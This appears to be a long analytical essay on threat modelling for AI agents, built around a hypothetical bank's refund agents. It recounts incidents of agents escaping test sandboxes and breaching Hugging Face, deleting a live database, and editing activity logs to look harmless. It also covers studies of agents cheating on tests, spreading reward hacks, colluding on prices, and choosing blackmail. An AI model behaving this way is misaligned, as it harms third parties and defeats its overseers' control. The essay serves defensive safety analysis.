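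Design-first modelling would have identified the risk at Replit before the incident. Accidental deletion was a familiar threat, and a diagram of the service would have shown an agent on the development side with direct access to live data. According to Fortune, Masad's fixes included automatic separation of the development and production databases and better ways to restore data. Anyone can test the separation by trying to change live data from the development side.

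OpenAI had also anticipated this threat. Its report says that the sandbox's controls addressed "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". The control failed because the agents found unknown flaws in the service it relied on. A more detailed threat list might have added a second barrier, but OpenAI also missed several chances to act on what its existing controls detected. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the internal service after discovering that agents had taken it over. The company repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet.

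OpenAI partly blames how it classified the problem, writing that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The dispute over whether a threat needs an adversary therefore has practical consequences. If neither the security team nor the safety team is responsible for misbehaviour without an attacker, an alert may reach somebody who has no authority to stop the agent. OpenAI now plans to specify who must respond and who may halt a test.

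Design-first modelling does worse when the victims are outside the system. STRIDE treats outsiders mostly as sources of danger to the elements on a diagram. In AISI's test, an open-source maintainer needed protection from one of those elements, the agent. A team could ask whether its agent might impersonate people in outgoing messages, but it would more naturally ask who might impersonate those people to the agent. The word "harmful" in TH06 covers harm to third parties but doesn't prompt a team to consider who they might be.

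A harm-first analysis starts by deciding who could lose something. AISI could have written a constraint that agents may act only on machines inside the test, and tested it by trying to reach other machines. For Replit, the unsafe commands that STPA looks for would include deleting live data during a freeze. These constraints are easy to write after the event, and none of the four organisations' accounts mentions such a hazard analysis. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If a constraint depends on what a model can do, the organisation needs to review it whenever it changes the model.

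The AI companies' harm-first documents were too general for these incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings, including a separate argument that its threat modelling is sufficient, but the chapter is about catastrophes, not incidents like a false police tip. Anthropic has since published case studies meant to provide "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", including an agent that alters records and one that hides a change to code. These are specific enough for a bank to test. For example, it can give its agent a task that would be easier if a record were different, then check whether the agent changes the record.

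Evidence from the Hugging Face incident is fairly favourable to output filtering, one of TH06's two controls. OpenAI offers customers a similar safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run and blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. However, the test used a known attack, and a reviewer that recognises a break-in may still allow a £200 refund.

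### Treating the agent as an insider

People who start from attackers can reasonably reply that an agent's actions leave the same traces as an intruder's, whatever the agent intends, so a defender can use the same methods against both.

Hugging Face's response supports them. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent mattered for the law and for the two companies' relations, but it had made no difference to the defence. General security monitoring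 also caught AISI's agent by flagging data that left through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour.

Unlike an ordinary intruder, an agent has legitimate access, so its closest human equivalent is an insider. Anthropic made this comparison after testing 16 models in simulated scenarios, in some of which models chose blackmail or corporate espionage. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which the company likens such a model to a "previously-trusted coworker" who begins to work against the employer. In the original study, Anthropic reported that models often disobeyed direct commands not to behave this way, but that it had seen no such case in real deployments.

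The comparison is useful because banks have long experience with insiders. They divide sensitive tasks between people, restrict each clerk's access and check the records for suspicious patterns. An audit that looks for staff splitting payments to stay below their approval limit would also find behaviour (a), because three refunds of £200 on one claim look the same whether a clerk or an agent ordered them. Comparing the agent to an insider is therefore a better way to identify (a) than imagining a fraudulent customer.

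*A Systematic Survey* makes the stronger claim that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", which it compares to an employee who sincerely holds a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The claim follows from the survey's definition, under which the agent behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only later, but it doesn't establish that such agents are common. OpenAI and AISI both discovered serious misbehaviour during tests, so testing catches at least some of it. Anthropic's study gives some support to the worry that tests miss misbehaviour, though, because Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

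The argument from traces works only if the action looks unusual. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police through the form the public uses, and Replit's agent deleted the database with access it already had. In cases like these, a defender who waits for signs of an intruder will see none before the damage occurs.

More fundamentally, attacker-first modelling reasons from a goal, and an agent may not have a stable one. A dishonest clerk who wants money today will probably want money next month. IST interprets the 2026 incidents in cyber tests as agents trying to complete the task at hand, or to appear to, with no broader aim. If so, their goals would change with the next task. Hugging Face could reasonably have listed thieves, competitors and foreign governments as likely attackers, but would be unlikely to have thought of someone looking for the answers to a test.

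What an agent does may also depend on what it believes about its situation, which outsiders cannot easily know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four earlier cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a research model that recognised a real company's name and treated the company as out of bounds. Mythos 5, by contrast, still took offensive actions when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

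A model's conduct in one incident does not reliably predict its conduct in the next. In its four cases, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task. In AISI's test, after someone challenged Mythos 5 in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI cannot say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. A new version of a model may also behave differently. In reconstructions of Anthropic's incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% with two newer models, according to Security Affairs. A bank that had profiled its agent as an insider would have to redo the profile after an update.

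Attacker-first modelling can avoid part of this difficulty by using the assigned task as the goal. The team imagines someone who cares only about finishing the task, and works out what that person would do with the agent's access. This fits what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in single-minded pursuit of an assignment. Such a person might well steal the solutions to an assigned hacking test, and would soon think of settling a £600 claim by paying it in three parts.

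The exercise would not have predicted the deletion at Replit, because wiping the database served no known purpose. It would also miss an agent with a motive of its own, such as one in Anthropic's case studies that disobeys its instructions in order to protect another model. To cover these cases, a bank has to decide which actions it could not undo or tolerate and withhold the access they require, even if it has no convincing explanation of why an agent would take them.

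## Whether each approach covers behaviour that arises between agents

Profiling each agent as a possible insider would not help the bank anticipate behaviour (c), in which its two agents come to approve each other's work without checking it. This can happen without either agent having a bad motive or unusual permissions, and either might check carefully with a different partner. A threat list may not be able to include effects like this before anyone has seen them.

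*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 risks that arise between agents. Most resemble things people do in organisations, such as tacitly agreeing to keep prices high or deferring to a senior colleague. Anyone who knows a little about markets would expect cartels, even though nobody could infer one from a description of a single shopkeeper. People still disagree about how useful it is to name a risk such as "collusion" before anyone has observed the system in question.

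### What FINOS lists for groups of agents

A bank would naturally look for (c) in FINOS's catalog for multi-agent systems. It contains 25 capabilities, 32 threats and 23 controls. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture* divides such a system into layers, from the application a customer uses to the logs that engineers read.

FINOS's capability for agents that work together, *Agent collaboration and orchestration patterns*, covers supervisors that divide work among other agents, routing by skill, and agents that use other agents as tools. FINOS links three threats to it. Two of them, runaway costs and use beyond the purpose the firm has tested, could affect a single agent. The third, TH31 (*Multi-agent collaboration compromise*), is the only one of the 32 threats mainly about what agents do to one another. It begins with "Malicious or compromised agents" that inject harmful data, contaminate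 shared resources or impersonate more privileged agents. The bank's agents are neither malicious nor compromised, so TH31 does not cover (c).

The only control linked to TH31 isolates agents and their memory and restricts the messages between them. This could stop a false note from spreading, but it would do nothing about (c). The reviewing agent has to see the service agent's refunds to review them, and no message between the two looks harmful. Other controls in the FINOS catalog would help more, but a bank would not reach them by following the links from TH31. They include testing entire workflows before launch and after important changes, and recording each agent's decisions.

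FINOS lists no threats for three capabilities: routing requests to agents, routing connections to MCP servers, and anomaly detection. It lists three threats for a similar capability, routing calls to language models, so the missing entries look more like gaps than considered judgements. This is unfortunate, because asking what could go wrong with these capabilities leads quite close to (c). A router might send all of one agent's refunds to the same reviewer, so that the pair builds up a long history. Anomaly detection might compare this week's approvals with last week's and treat a slow decline in checking as normal.

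The gaps probably come from the way FINOS compiled the catalog. FINOS also publishes an AI Governance Framework, a list of risks and safeguards for financial firms that use generative AI, and it calls those risks "the grounding source for every threat in this catalog". FINOS's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, names the framework's agent risks, numbered 24 to 29. The catalog's last six threats, TH27 to TH32, cover the same six subjects in the same order. So although the catalog is organised by capability, FINOS started with an existing list of risks and attached them to capabilities. A capability that matched no risk on that list would have no threats.

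The catalog also leaves out some of the framework's content. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, the risk behind TH31, describes five ways problems can spread between agents. One begins with "Design flaws" and another with "Failures or compromises in one agent", so neither requires an attacker. TH31 mentions all five but attributes each to malicious or compromised agents. The framework also warns that staff may accept an AI system's output without enough review because they treat it as a human expert. This warning would describe (c) fairly well if "staff" were replaced with "another agent". TH14, the corresponding threat in the catalog, keeps the part about using a system beyond its purpose but omits the excessive trust.

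All five financial examples of this risk in version 3 of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, released on 26 October 2026, still involve compromised agents. FINOS advised the Financial Stability Board to encourage "versioned, living risk taxonomies", so it could reasonably update its own taxonomy to include failures caused by interactions between sound agents.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

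*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence that sound agents can go wrong together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each before starting it. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test by writing such code had therefore cheated.

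Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The size of the effect depends on the setting. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats on the record, the same model cheated 44% of the time when there were none and 96% when there was one.

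An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats on the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a demonstration of how to do it. Rejection removes the permission, but the agents can still see how to pass the test.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone who were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. A capability list would not include the sentence, and because it was true and looked harmless, a reviewer drawing a diagram or imagining an attacker would have no reason to object to it.

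The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and labelled nothing as accepted. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final rate of cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In the team experiments, warnings were less effective if they came after the cheat had been labelled as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

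Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start by itself. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated, although DeepMind had told them not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating. According to Vaid, the agents that reported it had no way to stop it.

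The lesson for the bank is mainly about how it labels refunds. If its system marks a refund "approved" whenever the reviewing agent raises no objection, both agents' notes will fill up with approvals, whether or not anyone checked the claims. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Similarly, the bank could let the agents record refunds as correct only after staff have checked a sample of them.

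However, some of Vaid's results make (c) look less likely. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Behaviour (c) needs a habit that survives from case to case for months, largely through notes, but the habits in these experiments spread quickly and often didn't last. The experiments also involve only programming, where an agent copies something it has seen, which is different from ceasing to check.

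The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study, cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A bank cannot safely assume that a model will behave well in a new team because it did so in a previous one.

### Collusion depends on the partner

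Pricing experiments show even more clearly that an effect can depend on which agents are paired, rather than on either agent alone. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models acted as competing sellers that repeatedly set prices. The baseline was the static Nash equilibrium, the price at which no seller could gain by changing its own price if there were only one round. Two patient agents, set to value future profits highly, reached prices about 22% above this baseline and gave avoiding a price war as their reason. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised prices by only about 10%.

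When the partner used Q-learning, an older technique that learns by trial and error, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds because the Q-learning agent could not interpret the price signals that the language model used to propose cooperation. Three sellers could reach even higher prices than two, though more slowly, while a fourth brought prices down. The same patient agent, with the same specification, could therefore take part in strong collusion, weak collusion or none.

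Cutting off communication between agents may not stop them from colluding. In the pricing game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A control that restricts messages between agents, like the one FINOS links to TH31, would not have prevented this. Huang and colleagues add that telling agents not to collude was often insufficient when collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it.

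The evidence is weaker for agents that are supposed to cooperate, as the bank's are. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a secret channel without suggesting that they misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates than it had without the channel. Random variation alone would produce that result for about half of the models, so the experiment gives little reason to expect agents with a shared task to start colluding. The bank should still be careful about what it rewards, because if it scores both agents on how many claims they close, each gains when the other approves quickly.

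### Lists written for groups of agents

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) list that last possibility in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They compared OWASP's guide with research on the security of multi-agent systems and identified 17 classes of threat that the guide handles inadequately, ten of them missing and seven covered only in part.

One of the seven is "emergent collusion". Its example is a verifier that always accepts another agent's output to keep the success rate high. According to the paper, OWASP's guide warns about the loss of trust between agents but not about agents that validate each other's work. In another example, a verifier accepts a function that does not exist "based on prior trust". Together, the two examples contain most of (c). They settle part of the disagreement by showing that people can name an effect between agents in advance,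 provided they think about groups and not only about attackers.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe their field as anticipatory because it covers what could happen as well as what has happened. One of their entries, based on an earlier attack on the xz utils software, describes a long campaign of AI-generated messages to manipulate the maintainers of open-source software. The agent in AISI's test later put similar pressure on a maintainer. The entry was about attacks, but a team that had read it could have thought to restrict whom its agents may contact.

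The paper also lists a threat created by security measures. A filter that cleans up messages between agents may remove context that the recipient needs. At the bank, a filter that hid personal details could also hide the claim number, so the reviewing agent could not tell that three refunds belonged to one claim.

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published a shorter list. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that a single organisation controls, and warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six failure modes, all of which could occur at the bank:

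| Failure mode | What happens | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's errors pass to others, which reinforce them | The service agent misreads a claim, and the reviewing agent relies on its summary |
| Communication failures between agents | Messages lose information, or agents misread them or go round in circles | The reviewing agent writes "reduce by £50", and the service agent pays £50 |
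| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Both agents accept the same forged receipt |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently | The reviewing agent approves a refund because the service agent sounds certain |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or does | Each agent assumes that the other has checked the claim |
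| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own goal, and the overall result is worse | The service agent is rewarded for speed and leaves out details that the reviewer needs |

Behaviour (c) combines conformity bias with a deficient theory of mind. A team that worked through these six headings would have a good chance of finding it, and a better chance than with FINOS's catalog or STRIDE. The list starts from the ways groups fail, which is not one of the four starting points. Reid and colleagues present these failures partly by analogy with people.

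The analogy with people is least reliable for monoculture, because agents built on one model are more alike than any two clerks. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision to make, with the decisive facts divided among them. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent holding all the facts was almost always right. Groups using the strongest model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%. A second agent is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second member of staff, particularly if it runs on the same model and sees only what the first agent passes on.

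### What only observation can find

The bank can look for a problem that has a name, such as "conformity bias", but still not know how likely its own agents are to develop it. Reid and colleagues recommend using several kinds of evidence to estimate this, because scientists understand language models too poorly for any single test to be reliable. An organisation starts with simulations, then tests in stages with increasing exposure to real consequences. It also studies data from the running system, compares the results with a suitable baseline, and has a red team search for hidden weaknesses. At every stage it should consider validity, including whether a test measures what it is meant to and whether the results match what happens in practice.

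For (c), the bank could start by running several months' worth of old claims through copies of both agents. This might take only a few days, since the agents' notes grow with the number of cases, not with time. The bank would plant wrong refunds among the claims and compare the experienced pair with a fresh pair whose notes are empty. If the experienced pair catches fewer of the planted errors, the habit has begun to form. The bank could also run a service agent without a reviewer as a second baseline, to show how much the review adds.

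In the next stage, the agents could handle live claims while staff approve every payment. After that, the agents could pay small refunds themselves. The bank would need to keep planting errors throughout, because a fall in corrections may mean that the reviewing agent has stopped checking or that the service agent has improved, and ordinary logs do not always show which.

Planting one wrong refund a week in the live system would not be enough on its own. If the reviewing agent's chance of catching an error fell from 95% to 80%, it would still have about a one in six chance (0.8⁸) of catching all eight errors planted over two months, in which case the bank would notice nothing. A simulation with 200 planted errors would produce about 40 misses instead of 10, which is hard to overlook. The live test would show whether the simulation's results apply to real customers.

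The service agent's half of (c) needs its own test, because the agent is supposed to look for corrections before it pays. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt mention "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately delay or corrupt messages to see how a system responds. The bank could hold back the reviewing agent's replies for an hour and see whether the service agent waits for them or pays anyway.

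All four starting points can help the bank design these tests. A carefully worded capability list would record that the reviewing agent can approve a refund without opening the claim, so the bank could log how often this happens. A diagram would show whether the reviewing agent has its own access to the claim or relies on the service agent's account of it. Thinking about attackers suggests which errors to plant, since a fraudster would gain most from a lapse in checking. A harm-first analysis defines failure as paying a wrong refund, so the bank would not count disagreement between the agents as a success in itself.

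But the bank could not tell from any of these analyses whether its two agents will stop checking, after how many cases, or which sentence in their instructions would cause it. Vaid's acceptance sentence and the pricing experiments suggest that the answers depend on details too small to appear in a threat model, so the bank has to repeat the tests whenever it changes a model or rewrites the instructions. A good result is also weaker evidence if the agents detect that they are in a simulation.

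The bank can run such tests because it controls both agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes this situation from two others. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. For each risk it selects, the report identifies who can act. The deploying organisation is less able to apply the available controls under federated governance than when it controls every agent, and less able still in open environments.

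The service agent may already be closer to an open environment than the bank's diagram shows, because it answers email from anyone. If customers start using their own AI agents to write claims, those agents may discover which wording gets a claim paid without questions. The bank could log and test only its own side of the exchange.

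## How the completeness of a threat list can be measured

The last of the four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto is whether the team did the job well enough. Anyone can go through a threat list and judge whether each entry could really happen, but it is much harder to tell what the list leaves out. The bank could follow all four methods and still not know whether it had found most of its threats or a third of them, because nobody has the full list to compare with.

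Researchers use two measures for this. Precision is the share of listed threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that are on the list:

recall = threats found ÷ (threats found + threats missed)

A claim that a method "covers" some percentage of threats is a claim about recall, so someone must have estimated how many threats the method missed. That estimate may come from an expert, a published list, a language model or a statistical calculation, and the reliability of the claim depends on that source.

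### Experiments with STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. Ten teams took part in the first two years, and four more in a third year, when the system also had login and access controls. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 master's students, in 27 teams, analyse a home monitoring system in a four-hour session. About half of the teams used STRIDE per element and the rest used STRIDE per interaction.

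| Group | Correct threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 4.35 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 3.27 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The simpler variant had significantly higher recall, and the two did not differ significantly on any other measure. STRIDE per interaction was better for the leak in behaviour (b), but beginners evidently miss more threats with it overall. Tuma and Scandariato suspect that its more complicated documentation is the reason.

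Both studies measured recall against a limited list of threats, so the figures mean less than they seem to. In the publishing study, the students had a book with 12 trees of example threats, and the experts counted a threat as missed if it was in the trees, applied to the system, and did not appear in the team's report. The teams therefore missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats in a book they already had. A threat also had to match an entry in the trees to count as correct, so something like the three £200 refunds in behaviour (a) could have been marked incorrect. In the home monitoring study, Tuma drew up the list of correct threats for each team's diagram, which is more flexible but still limits the total to what one expert noticed.

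The teams' results also varied widely. In the publishing study, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. The figure "STRIDE finds about a third of threats" is therefore a poor guide to what a bank's own team would find, particularly as all of these participants were students.

A simple count also gives every threat equal weight. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. People using either method found the same number of threats in a given time, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

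Later researchers have often measured only what is easy to measure. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the variants again on productivity and precision, but not on recall, the only measure on which they had differed before.

### Comparisons on AI systems

The evaluation of *Auspex* (2025), an AI assistant for threat modelling, has the same gap. Security experts judged whether each threat it generated was realistic or a false positive. They mostly agreed that Auspex improved their work, but this kind of test cannot reveal threats that Auspex missed.

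One way to look for omissions is to compare a threat list with a published one. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They checked each method's results against OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications. Nine of the ten entries were relevant to the system. One method found threats under three of them, and the other two under four. None found excessive agency, the entry closest to behaviour (a).

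This is useful evidence that methods built for AI can still overlook what an agent does on its own authority. But a score of four out of nine measures agreement with OWASP more than completeness, because finding a threat that OWASP left out doesn't raise the score. The comparison also covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which entries.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents pay for purchases. To check the catalogue, they compared it with the output of a separate tool, STRIDE-GPT. They also built working attacks for all eight threats that they rated high-risk. The attacks are strong evidence that those eight threats are real, but they don't help to show whether the catalogue is missing any.

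A catalogue like this can still help a bank find gaps in its own list. One of the catalogue's security requirements is that repeated payments under a single authorisation must stay within "all cumulative limits". A team that compared this with the bank's limit of £200 per refund would have a good chance of noticing (a).

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In the most ambitious attempt to measure coverage for agents, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%.

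For each threat, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific safeguard. "Coverage" is the share of threats on which a framework scored at least 2. Of the 193 threats, OWASP, the leading framework, covered 126 (65.3%) but scored 3 on only 28 (14.5%).

The paper's summary also claims that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". That cannot be right if coverage has the same meaning throughout, because OWASP covers 65.3% of the total. A framework that covered at most half of every category would cover at most half of the total.

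The claim seems to be a misstatement of a different result. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores in each category across all 16 frameworks and found that no category reached 1.6, which they treat as the point where most frameworks offer meaningful coverage. This describes the frameworks as a group, so it is compatible with OWASP doing well. The threshold is also questionable. On this scale,

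mean score = 1 + share scoring at least 2 + share scoring 3

For OWASP, that gives 1 + 0.653 + 0.145 = 1.798, which matches the published average. The highest category mean is 1.578, for memory poisoning. That mean doesn't rule out majority coverage, because more than half of the scores could be 2 or higher if few of them are 3s.

The same formula supports the paper's finding about its weakest category, non-determinism, which concerns agents that behave differently from one run to the next. The category's mean score of 1.231 implies that at most 23.1% of its scores were 2 or higher, so the frameworks give these threats little coverage under any definition of a majority.

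It is less clear that these are the right threats to ask about. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems and prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One certified specialist in agentic AI reviewed these first, and the scoring used 193 main items. A reviewer can remove an implausible threat fairly easily, but is much less likely to notice that one is missing from a list of 1,700. The 65.3% therefore measures OWASP's coverage of threats that one model suggested and one person accepted, which may be far from its coverage of the threats that exist.

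The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI models, including those in NIST's publications. That suits a study of multi-agent systems, but it excludes many of the threats that older frameworks cover best. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored 48.7% on this test, which was designed to leave out threats NIST had already covered.

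How the items are grouped also matters. Non-determinism and data leakage have 34 items each, while injection has seven, so even excellent advice on injection adds less than 4% to a framework's total. Only about six items separate OWASP from the two frameworks tied for second place, so a different grouping could plausibly change the order.

Five items were not covered by any framework. Three involve particular planning algorithms that the bank's agents may not use. A fourth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is too vague for any framework to address directly. The bank can learn little about its own system from these gaps.

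Finally, a framework can include a threat that its users don't find, and coverage scores for documents don't count these misses. If a team found 36% of the relevant entries in a list that covered 65% of the threats, it would identify about 23% of the threats. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from unrelated studies.

### Estimating what two analysts missed

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection missed.

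Suppose two analysts study the bank separately. One finds 20 threats and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second analyst found 10 of the first analyst's 20, or half. If that analyst finds half of all threats, the 15 must be half of the total, which is therefore 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different threats, so they probably missed about five. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small numbers and gives (21 × 16) ÷ 11 − 1, or about 29.5 threats in total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies Chapman's version to links between mathematical results.

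The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 8 threats in common instead of 10, the simple formula gives a total of 37.5, implying that the analysts have missed about ten. Somebody therefore has to decide carefully whether "agent emails data to a stranger" and "prompt injection through a customer's message" are the same threat, because two wrong decisions like this can double the estimated number missed.

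The method also assumes that the analysts search independently. If both use the same OWASP list, they will find many of the same threats and miss many of the same others. The large overlap will make the estimate too low, and the bank will think its list is more complete than it is. Two analyses by the same language model are likely to have the same problem.

Analysts who start from different places can produce the opposite error. If one thinks about attackers and the other about losses, they might have only three threats in common. The formula then gives an estimated total of 100 threats, with 68 missed. The bank may have 68 unknown threats, or the overlap may be small because the analysts were looking for different things.

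The other assumption is that every threat is equally easy to find. Emergent behaviour violates it most seriously. Suppose the bank has 50 threats. Thirty are ordinary, and the first analyst finds two thirds of these while the second finds half. The other 20 are emergent behaviours that neither would think of after reading the descriptions of the agents. The analysts will again find about 20 and 15 threats, with about 10 in common. The formula still gives 30, but they have missed 25 threats instead of five. They cannot tell from their lists whether the bank has 30 threats or 50.

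Better statistics can help only a little. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for some defects being harder to find and some people being better at finding them. These models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. Adding more inspectors does not reveal a threat that none of them has any chance of finding. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the estimated total always rests on some assumption that the data cannot test.

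The number of threats may also change while the analysts are counting. Behaviour (c), in which the bank's two agents gradually stop checking each other's work, may not exist in the first week and may disappear after a model update. For the bank, capture-recapture is most useful as a warning to keep looking, for example when it gives an estimate of 20 missed threats. An estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop looking, because new threats may appear after the count.

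*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that the next user will meet a defect that nobody has seen, rather than counting threats. If s kinds of defect have each appeared exactly once in n encounters, the estimate is s ÷ n. For example, if staff thoroughly review 1,000 randomly chosen cases and three kinds of problem each appear exactly once, the chance that the next case contains a new kind of problem is about 3 in 1,000. In tests on artificial data, the estimate was on average equal to or slightly above the true value.

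This suits agents better because it allows for some problems being much rarer than others. But it works only if staff recognise problems and the agents and customers stay much the same. It also measures how often new problems occur, not how much damage they do, so one rare, unforeseen problem could still ruin a bank with a very low figure.

### Incidents, red teams and agreement

The most convincing test of a threat list is whether it predicted what later went wrong. The bank would date and lock the list, wait for incidents, and count those that matched an entry specific enough to guide the choice of a control. Serious incidents are rare, so the estimate would be imprecise. If a list predicted three incidents out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The incidents that companies make public also may not be typical.

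A red team can produce evidence much faster. It attacks the running system without seeing the threat list, and somebody then counts the findings that match no entry. Each of these is a definite omission, so this is the most useful measure for a team that wants to improve its list. A perfect result is weaker evidence, because even if 20 findings all match entries, the rate of unmatched findings could be as high as 14%. An ordinary red team will also look mainly for attacks like the leak. To find (a) or (c), the bank would have to ask it to look for any bad outcome and let the agents work for long stretches without interference.

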